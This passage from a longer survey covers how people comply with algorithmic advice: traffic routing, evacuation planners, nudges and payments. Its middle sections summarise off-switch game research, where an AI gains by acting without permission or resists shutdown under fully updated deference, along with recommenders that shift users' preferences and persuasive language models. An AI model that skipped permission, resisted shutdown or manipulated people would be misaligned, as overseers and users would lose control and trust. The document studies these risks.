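On Pigou's roads, a planner that directs less than half of the traffic should send all the traffic it directs to the wide road. Directing 10% of drivers lowers the average travel time from 60 to 54.6 minutes, and directing 30% lowers it to 47.4. The 47.4 minutes matches the earlier result because 60% compliance among half the drivers also puts 30% of all drivers on the wide road. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) likewise describes the directed travellers as people who comply with advice. But a theorem about Stackelberg routing assumes that they comply.

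The theorems concern the price of anarchy, which is the average time that results when drivers choose freely, divided by the lowest possible average. On Pigou's roads it is 60/45, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden proved that if all the roads run side by side between the same two places, and travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, a planner can always bring the ratio down to

$$\frac{4}{3+\alpha}$$

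or less. Directing 30% of the traffic therefore guarantees an average no more than about 21% above the best possible. On Pigou's roads the result is much better than the guarantee, only 5% above it.

*Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) proves that directing the self-driving cars lowers the price of anarchy in road networks of any shape, again assuming that travel times rise in a straight line with traffic. Real roads slow down more sharply as they fill up. Vincenzo Bonifaci and colleagues showed in 2010 that if travel times can rise in any way, no guarantee based only on the share of traffic being directed holds for every network.

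Directing a small share of drivers may achieve nothing, even when travel time rises linearly with traffic. Suppose the wide road takes 45 minutes instead of 60. Without a planner, 75% of drivers use the narrow road, which then also takes 45 minutes. If the planner directs 20% of the traffic to the wide road, enough of the other drivers choose the narrow road that it still carries 75%. Nobody's journey gets shorter until the planner directs more than a quarter of the traffic. Directing 40% reduces the average journey to 39.6 minutes. A trial with few participants could therefore fail even if all of them complied.

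### Drivers asked to take a detour for others

Some of the largest trials took place around Amsterdam, where about 20,000 drivers tried an app that spread traffic over different routes. *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial* reports that these drivers followed half of the route advice they received while driving, which the evaluators considered high. Traffic did not improve significantly, probably because participants were too small a share of all drivers.

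Google had more success by asking much less of drivers. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten American cities. Google's researchers chose about 100 congested stretches of road in each city. On some days Google Maps worked as usual, and on others it steered drivers away from those stretches when another route took a similar time. Fewer than 2% of trips got a different recommendation. Median speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen stretches and by about 0.35% on all the roads affected, including those that received extra traffic.

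This is good evidence that a planner can improve real traffic by changing a small share of recommendations. It is little evidence of whether drivers will accept a slower route to help others, because the alternative routes took about as long and Arora and Kreidieh give no compliance rate. Because the experiment alternated between days, other drivers also had little time to discover that the busy roads had become faster and return to them, as they do in the example with the 45-minute road.

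Vosough and Roncoli (2024), in *Achieving social routing via navigation apps*, openly asked drivers to accept slower routes. In a survey, 66 people in Helsinki and Amsterdam imagined a 20-minute trip and said how much longer they would drive to make the city safer, cleaner or more pleasant to live in. In every version of the question, at least 93% said they would accept some detour. Then 36 of them used a navigation app that offered both the fastest route and one that avoided school zones or residential areas. They chose the route that avoided these areas on 47% of trips in Helsinki and 62% in Amsterdam.

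The gap is a reason not to base plans on what people say they would do, though the two figures aren't quite comparable. The survey counted anyone who would accept up to two extra minutes as willing, while the app's suggested routes sometimes added more. The Amsterdam figure also comes from only 29 route requests. All these drivers had volunteered, and some might have taken the slower route without being asked, so compliance could be lower in the general population.

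These detours helped residents and schoolchildren, not other drivers. For detours meant to reduce congestion, Vosough and Roncoli cite a Dutch study in which people accepted the advice in 57% of their survey answers but followed it only 31% of the time on real roads. When the researchers asked 13 drivers why they had refused, only three cited the extra time. The detours in that study were short, between two and seven minutes.

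In another survey that Vosough and Roncoli cite, 80% of people accepted a detour that added 10% to their journey. Acceptance fell steadily as the detour grew, and dropped markedly once it added more than 30%. On Pigou's roads, the detour at the best split takes twice as long as the other road. A planner that measured compliance with two-minute detours would therefore greatly overestimate how many drivers would accept this detour.

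People also have practical reasons not to follow a plan. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers* (2019) found that drivers, mostly from the Philippines and Japan, left recommended routes when the roads were unfamiliar or seemed unsuitable, or when the app's information didn't match what they could see. A planner can fix some of these problems without asking anyone to be more generous.

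How much travel time this kind of routing could save depends on the network. The Amsterdam evaluation cites theoretical savings of 10% to 30% of total travel time, but *Travelers' Compliance With Social Routing Advice*, which modelled a large real road network, puts the possible saving at 3.6%. If the gain is that small, drivers may never notice that their detours helped anyone.

### Advice that gains and loses credibility

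Drivers notice when advice makes their journey slower, and they may remember it the next time. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes this in a model of evacuations. Every 15 minutes, a planner decides what share of each group of departing travellers to send along each route. Travellers either follow the recommendation or take their usual route to the same destination.

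The chance that travellers comply depends on five numbers that the planner doesn't know at first: their general willingness to comply, and the effects of extra travel time, familiarity with the route, congestion and the quality of recent advice. With the values used in the tests, about 72% of travellers comply if the recommended route is moderately familiar, uncongested and as fast as the usual one, and 60% of recent advice was good. If the recommended route takes 15 minutes longer, only 26% comply.

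The quality of recent advice is a score between 0 and 1. Let $\tau$ be the current score and $g$ the share of the latest recommendations that took at most 5% longer than the traveller's usual route would have. Recommendations that match the usual route don't count. The new score is

$$\tau_{\text{new}}=0.8\,\tau+0.2\,g.$$

If the score starts at 0.6 and all the advice is bad for half an hour, the score falls to 0.38, and compliance in the example falls from 72% to 68%. Then half an hour of good advice brings the score back to about 0.6. Real trust may be harder to regain than to lose, but the formula doesn't allow for this.

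The score also penalises the kind of advice needed in Pigou's road example. A driver sent to the wide road spends 60 minutes instead of 42, so the recommendation counts as bad even though it helps everyone else. If the planner keeps making such recommendations, the score falls towards zero and fewer people comply. The planner therefore has to look beyond a single period to decide which detours are worth the loss of credibility.

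Guo and colleagues trained a planner on simulated evacuations and tested it on part of the highway network of Eastern Massachusetts. Four groups, each starting with 1,053 people, had three hours to reach safety, and more people arrived during that time. All their usual routes shared one stretch of road, where an incident could cut capacity by 80%. The planner kept updating its estimates of compliance and road conditions. It aimed to minimise total travel time plus penalties of 5 hours for each person still on the road at the end and 20 hours for each person who had not yet left.

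| How the planner chose routes | Average cost (hours) | Average in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Planned for the full three hours and learned about compliance | 3,318 | 3,571 |
| Considered only current departures but knew the true compliance formula | 3,505 | 3,770 |
| Considered only current departures and learned about compliance | 3,529 | 3,803 |
| Kept its first allocation throughout | 3,542 | 3,807 |
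| Split travellers equally among the routes | 7,981 | 15,123 |
| Gave no advice | 27,020 | 64,930 |

Planning ahead reduced the average cost by 5.3% compared with the best short-sighted planner, even though that planner had the exact formula for compliance. Most of the difference came from having fewer people still on the road at the end, 203 instead of about 230. Giving a short-sighted planner the exact formula, instead of having it learn the formula, reduced the average cost by less than 1%.

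Learning still helped the planner that looked ahead. Versions that never updated their initial estimates performed about 3% worse than versions that updated them. Versions that knew the true compliance formula and the current road conditions from the start were only 1 to 13 hours better than those that learned, and that difference could mostly be due to chance.

The test made advice unusually valuable, which helps explain the very large gain over no advice. Everyone's usual route went through the same bottleneck, and each group had a way round it that was only about 0.5% longer on empty roads. The planner could therefore help everyone without sending anyone far out of their way.

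More importantly, every traveller in these tests was simulated. They responded to advice according to the kind of formula the planner assumed, so the planner had to learn only the numbers in it. They always accepted their assigned destination, and the planner knew which route they would take if they refused its advice. The results show that the method can learn this kind of behaviour, but not that people in an evacuation behave this way. The experiment with language-model agents shows that simulations of drivers can be badly wrong about how a group behaves, although Guo and colleagues used a formula instead of language models.

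Research with people supports some parts of the model. Guo and colleagues cite studies in which drivers relied less on guidance after poor recommendations, and a study of hurricane evacuations in which familiar routes mattered. These studies don't provide the numbers for a particular city. How often commuters follow an app's detour is a poor substitute, because someone fleeing a fire may be more willing to obey an official, or less willing to risk an unfamiliar road.

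People under an evacuation order also decide whether to leave at all, a decision the model treats as already made. They can fail to comply by staying when told to leave or by leaving when told to stay. As Hurricane Rita approached Texas in 2005, more than two million people left the Houston area, many of them from places that officials had not told to evacuate. These extra evacuees filled roads that people in the most dangerous areas needed, and some drivers spent a whole day in traffic. A planner therefore needs to estimate each kind of noncompliance separately.

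## Responding when people refuse

When residents stay at home after an evacuation order, officials can try to find out whether they overlooked something, such as a relative who is too ill to move. They can also reword the order, offer free buses, threaten fines, or try to change how people feel about leaving. Only the first of these responses starts from the possibility that the people who refuse are right. Planners have similar choices whenever people reject their advice.

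### What a refusal can teach the planner

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine has reason to let people stop it. In the game, a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is whatever is best for the human, but it doesn't know how good the action would be for her.

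Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth +6 or −4 to the person it affects. Carrying it out whatever the person says is worth 1 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the person always knows whether the plan is good and the planner defers to them, they approve it when it is worth +6 and block it when it is worth −4, so deferring is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3 on average.

Now suppose the person judges wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

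$$0.5\,(1-\varepsilon)\times 6-0.5\,\varepsilon\times 4=3-5\varepsilon.$$

With a 20% error rate this is 2, which is still better than acting regardless. At 40% it is 1, which is no better.

More generally, let $p$ be the chance that the plan is good, $G$ the gain if it is, and $L$ the loss if it isn't. Deferring beats acting regardless when

$$(1-p)\,L\,(1-\varepsilon)>p\,G\,\varepsilon.$$

The left side is the harm the person prevents, and the right side is the benefit the person blocks by mistake. If the planner is 90% sure the plan is good, deferring to the person is worthwhile only if they err less than about 7% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

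A refusal is useful only if it depends on the quality of the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a human who presses a robot's off switch with lightning that happens to hit the robot. Someone who approves or blocks plans by tossing a coin has an error rate of 50%, and deferring to them is worth only 0.5. For similar reasons, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

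Whether a robot has reason to defer to a human depends on the robot's uncertainty as well as the human's judgement. A robot that is certain what an action is worth has reason to defer only to a perfectly rational human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct, but one that is too unsure of what people want will be ineffective. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

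What a planner should infer from a refusal also depends on how confident it was in the plan. Suppose someone who errs 20% of the time refuses a plan. If the planner had given the plan a 50% chance of being good, that chance falls to 20% and the plan's expected value is −2, so the planner should drop it. If it had started at 90%, the chance falls only to 69% and the expected value is about 2.9, so the planner would conclude that the person had probably made a mistake.

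All this assumes that the planner is trying to help the person who refuses. The invented clinic chose its evening plan to increase its own income. If income is all it cares about, it learns from a refusal that the patient dislikes evenings but has no reason to stop pressing.

### When the planner has reason not to ask

The case for deferring is weaker when answers can mislead. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant called Rob must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking it outright is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading, Rob does better to book without asking. An answer might mislead because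 Rob mishears Alice, or because she isn't honest about what she wants, even with herself.

Rob's decision may be reasonable if Rob has good reason to think Alice will like the hotel. But the game was meant to protect people from a machine with mistaken ideas about what they want. Neth points out that if people's answers can be misleading, that protection depends on the machine's initial beliefs, which may be as hard to get right as its goals.

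When a machine and a person each know something the other doesn't, the machine may also do better without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has obtained code for deleting some files. The code is equally likely to work with the old or the new version of the user's operating system. The assistant knows which version the code works with, but only the user knows which version the computer runs.

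| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs the old version** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs the new version** | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks permission but can't say which code it has. A user with the old version should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 on average, and a user with the new version should approve. If both versions are equally common, the average result is 1. The assistant can raise this to 1.75 by running old-version code immediately, since this does little harm, and asking only about new-version code.

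If the assistant could say which code it had, the user could approve only the combinations that work, and always asking would be worth 2. A planner should therefore explain what it knows when it makes a recommendation. Partial explanations don't always help, though. Garber and colleagues show that allowing limited communication can make the assistant defer less.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that some disobedience is desirable. A self-driving car should defer to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident. Milli and colleagues prove that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that infers what people want can do better than one that always obeys. The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct. If the model omits something the person cares about,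 the robot obeys less than it should, whereas adding irrelevant factors to the model makes it obey more. They therefore recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now.

The best-known objection to relying on a machine's uncertainty is that the uncertainty may not last. According to *Problem of fully updated deference*, a machine that can learn what people want by watching them will eventually have no further reason to defer. In the first example, a planner that expects to find out whether the plan is worth +6 or −4 can expect to gain 3 by waiting until it knows, but only 2 by deferring to someone who errs 20% of the time. A machine that foresees this may resist being switched off today so that it can act later. That would be harmless if it learned correctly, but a machine with a flawed way of learning would resist just as firmly.

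Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange about this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replied that a machine can become certain of a terrible goal only if its initial beliefs ruled out the true one. Otherwise it would act cautiously and ask permission while it still had something to learn. Even if its final estimate of what people want was 0.1% off, they would probably still be far better off than if they had relied on their own efforts. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops asking when it no longer expects to learn enough to justify asking, which can happen while it is still uncertain. He thinks any learning rule we now know how to state would leave the machine far from what people really value.

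Astral Codex Ten suggests that the disagreement is mainly about whether a machine could end up with a wrong picture of human wishes that nobody can correct. Ordinary planners already make lasting errors of this kind, such as the biases of the digital twins. It would be unwise to make people's right to refuse depend on how uncertain the planner is. A clinic, for example, can require a patient's consent for every booking, whatever its software calculates.

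A rule like this may not restrain a machine that can get round it. Some researchers therefore try to give the machine goals that make it accept correction, a property they call corrigibility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result holds only for a machine that already aims at the human's good, and proposes a way to make a machine with any goal accept updates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of goals that would guarantee that the machine defers to the human in a version of the game where the two have different information.

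### Giving the same advice in another form

People who reject a recommendation may accept it if they keep some control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to forecast the percentile ranks of 20 high school students on a maths test. Participants knew nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could also use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

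One group of participants had to choose between using only the model's forecasts and using only their own. A second group had the same choice, but those who chose the model could move each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles. In a third group, those who chose the model could replace 10 of its 20 forecasts. A fourth group saw the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked. People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could change its forecasts, and their final forecasts were more accurate as a result.

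In a second experiment, it made little difference how much people could change the forecasts. In a third, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied, more likely to think the model was better than they were, and more likely to use a model again. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result, but not necessarily a lot. People were also keener to use another participant's forecasts when they could change them, so the preference isn't specific to machines.

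Letting people adjust a model's forecasts can reduce the average error even when the adjustments make those forecasts worse, because more people may accept the model. Suppose people's own forecasts are off by 25 percentiles. If half of them accept a fixed model with an error of 17.5, the average error is 21.25. If 80% accept an adjustable version, and their changes raise its error to 18.5, the average error is 19.8. A limit of 10 percentiles on adjustments keeps any forecast from becoming more than 10 percentiles worse.

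A planner can also replace a stream of recommendations with one piece of general advice. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues developed an algorithm that compares what workers do with the best policy and picks the short tip that would close the most of the gap. In randomised experiments, people managed a virtual kitchen better with these tips than with tips chosen in more obvious ways. They also combined the tips with their own experience and found improvements the tips didn't cover. This works only if one simple rule can correct much of what people do wrong.

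Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested a stricter approach, in which the AI removes the options it considers worst and the person chooses from the rest. In their experiment, 1,600 people each played ten games in which a fire spread across a forest of 100 squares. At each step, the player chose one burning square to put out. An AI system scored every burning square from 0 to 1, and players could choose only squares whose scores were close enough to the best. If the permitted gap was 0.1 and three squares scored 1, 0.95 and 0.6, the player could choose either of the first two. (The system also added small random amounts to the scores.)

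With a gap of 1, players could choose any burning square, and with a gap of 0 they nearly always had to take the AI's top choice. Of the many values tested, a gap of about 0.1 worked best. With that gap, players did 29.65% better than people playing without help and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. So people could improve on the AI's results even though it was much better than they were, but only when it had first ruled out most of their mistakes.

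This method makes refusals impossible. A player can't choose a square the AI has removed, even if they know it is the best one. This rarely mattered in the game, because the AI's scores were good and it worked from the same state of the forest as the player. The method would work less well if a clinic offered only two evening slots to a patient who looks after a parent every evening. The clinic could add a third option, "none of these", and count how often patients choose it.

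The timing of advice can matter too. In *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 545 people either judged whether emails were genuine or fraudulent, or sorted blurry images into categories. Some participants chose when to see an AI's advice. Others were shown it when a program predicted that it would improve their answer. In the email task, people's answers matched the advice 96% of the time when they had asked for it and 85% when they hadn't. In the image task, the figures were 93% and 91%, a difference that could be due to chance.

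These figures measure agreement rather than compliance, and people who ask for advice may be more willing to take it. More agreement also did not mean better answers. Participants sorted emails about equally well in both groups, and they did better in the image task when the program chose (80% compared with 77%). Giacchetta and colleagues also analysed earlier email data, in which people were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% with advice on every email. A planner that gets too many refusals might therefore benefit from giving less advice.

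### Payments, defaults and penalties

If patients still refuse, the clinic can pay them to accept. So far, each acceptance has brought in £15 more on average, and each invitation has cost £10 in staff time. If the clinic pays £3 to each patient who accepts, it keeps £12 of the £15, and the share of invited patients who must accept for it to break even rises from 67% to 83%.

Suppose the payment raises compliance from 50% to 90%. Out of 100 patients, 40 more accept, which is worth £600. The payments total £270, because the clinic pays all 90 who accept, including the 50 who would have accepted anyway. The clinic keeps £8,080, compared with £7,750 without the payment and £8,000 without the evening plan. If compliance rose only to 80%, the clinic would keep £7,960, which is still less than with no evening plan.

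Payments also give patients a reason to mislead the clinic. Patients may accept an evening slot, collect £3 and stay away, so the clinic should pay only those who turn up. Patients who would have booked an evening anyway may learn to ask for a morning first and wait for the offer. The clinic's records would then show more patients reluctant to take evening slots and more persuaded by the payment, even though nobody's preferences had changed. As with the phone users in Nairobi, the planner has to consider how easily people can fake the behaviour it rewards.

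The clinic could instead use a default, which costs less, and book everybody into the evening unless they object. Suppose 90% now keep the slot, but the extra 40 patients are mostly people who didn't read the message, and only 70% of those 40 come. The clinic keeps £7,350, which is £400 less than when only half accepted. A default can therefore raise the number of people who accept and still make the result worse. Staff with a target for acceptances can also meet it by, for example, making the form for changing a slot hard to find.

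Penalties can change how people see refusal. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes how some Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, and the number stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, but the fine made lateness seem like something they could pay for. If a clinic fined patients for missing appointments, some might stop feeling that they ought to cancel. Others might cancel a minute before the appointment to avoid the fine, too late for the clinic to fill the slot.

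A penalty large enough to make people comply can also destroy the information in refusals. The plan in the earlier example is equally likely to be worth +6 or −4. A person who always knows which will accept even the bad plan if the penalty for refusing is 5, because losing 4 is better than losing 5. Compliance rises from 50% to 100%, but the average value of the plan falls from 3 to 1. A large enough payment for accepting would have the same effect on people's choices, though it would compensate them for the loss.

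### Making people fit the plan

A planner can also raise its success rate by changing what people want or how they behave. Suppose someone listens to jazz 60% of the time and folk music 40%. An app that always predicts jazz is right 60% of the time. If the app plays them mostly jazz until they choose jazz 95% of the time, the same prediction is right 95% of the time, although the app has learned nothing about them.

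David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike examine how this can happen without anyone intending it in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), whose title refers to an algorithm changing the data it will later receive. A program that learns only from the error of each prediction is not rewarded for making later ones easier. But developers often run several versions and keep the one with the best results over time, which can favour a version that has made its users more predictable. In simple simulations, adding this kind of selection sometimes produced such behaviour. The researchers prevented it by moving the programs between environments, so that none benefited from the changes it had caused.

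A program that plans many steps ahead has a more direct reason to influence people. Micah Carroll, who led the first Overcooked study described earlier, and colleagues examined this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They trained a model on records of past behaviour so that, before anyone used a new recommender, they could estimate how it would change users' preferences. They then penalised the recommender for moving preferences too far from how they would have developed without its interference. In simulations, the penalised recommenders avoided manipulating users and still kept them engaged. To use this method, a company would first have to decide which preference changes count as natural, which is difficult when people already get much of their music and news from recommenders.

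The off-switch game does not solve this problem. Suppose a patient values a plan at −4 now, but would value it at +6 after a month of persuasive messages. A planner that maximises later satisfaction, and subtracts 1 for the messages, would count this as a gain of 5, even though it is a loss by the patient's present wishes. Neth notes that an assistant may have an incentive to change people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy, even if it always lets people switch it off.

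Some changes of preference are welcome, as when a patient comes to enjoy a daily walk. Just asking people afterwards can't establish which changes are acceptable, because people who had been successfully manipulated would also be satisfied. The planner could ask people in advance whether they want to be influenced in this way, and tell them when it is happening. If the influence works only when people don't know about it, that is a reason to doubt the plan.

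### Changed opinions and changed actions

Recent experiments show that language models can change people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions did so by up to 27%. Adapting arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so an organisation that chooses a model only for its persuasiveness may get one that makes more false claims.

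In another 2025 experiment, *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had people take a quiz for money while a language model or a paid human tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. The model was more persuasive in both directions. People earned more when it steered them towards right answers and less when it steered them towards wrong ones.

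Choosing an answer in a quiz is easier than giving away money or changing a routine. In the charity experiment, talking to a language model made no clear difference to donations, and the British trial of personal advice relied on self-reports. These studies are much better evidence that AI can change what people say they think than that it can change what they do for months afterwards. If the clinic tries persuasive messages, it should therefore count how many patients come in the evening rather than how many say evenings are a good idea.

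### When higher compliance is a good aim

The case for raising compliance is strong when the advice is good and people refuse it for poor reasons. Most of the bail judges who overrode the algorithm did no better than chance. In the example with the +6 and −4 plan, deferring to people whose refusals are no better than chance is worth 0.5, and acting regardless is worth 1. If people refuse out of habit or because a form is badly designed, fixing the cause helps them and takes nothing from them. Accepting every refusal of a life-saving treatment, without checking that the patient understood the offer, does not show much respect for the patient.

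But the same methods also raise compliance with bad advice, and the planner often can't identify which of its recommendations are bad. The merchants who kept new car parts that the software recommended dropping corrected an error it had no data to detect. If everyone follows the same mistaken recommendation, everyone suffers at once, and nobody's results show that another choice was better. Keeping a small group without recommendations, as the clinic did to measure compliance, provides that comparison, but everyone else still suffers from the mistake.

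A planner should measure separately how often people accept good and bad advice. Suppose that at each of two clinics, half the recommendations are worth +6 if followed, half are worth −4, and any that are refused are worth nothing. At the first clinic, patients accept 90% of the good recommendations and 30% of the bad ones, so overall compliance is 60% and the average recommendation is worth 2.1. At the second, patients accept 95% of both, and the average recommendation is worth 0.95. A manager who compared only the compliance rates would wrongly conclude that the second clinic was doing better.
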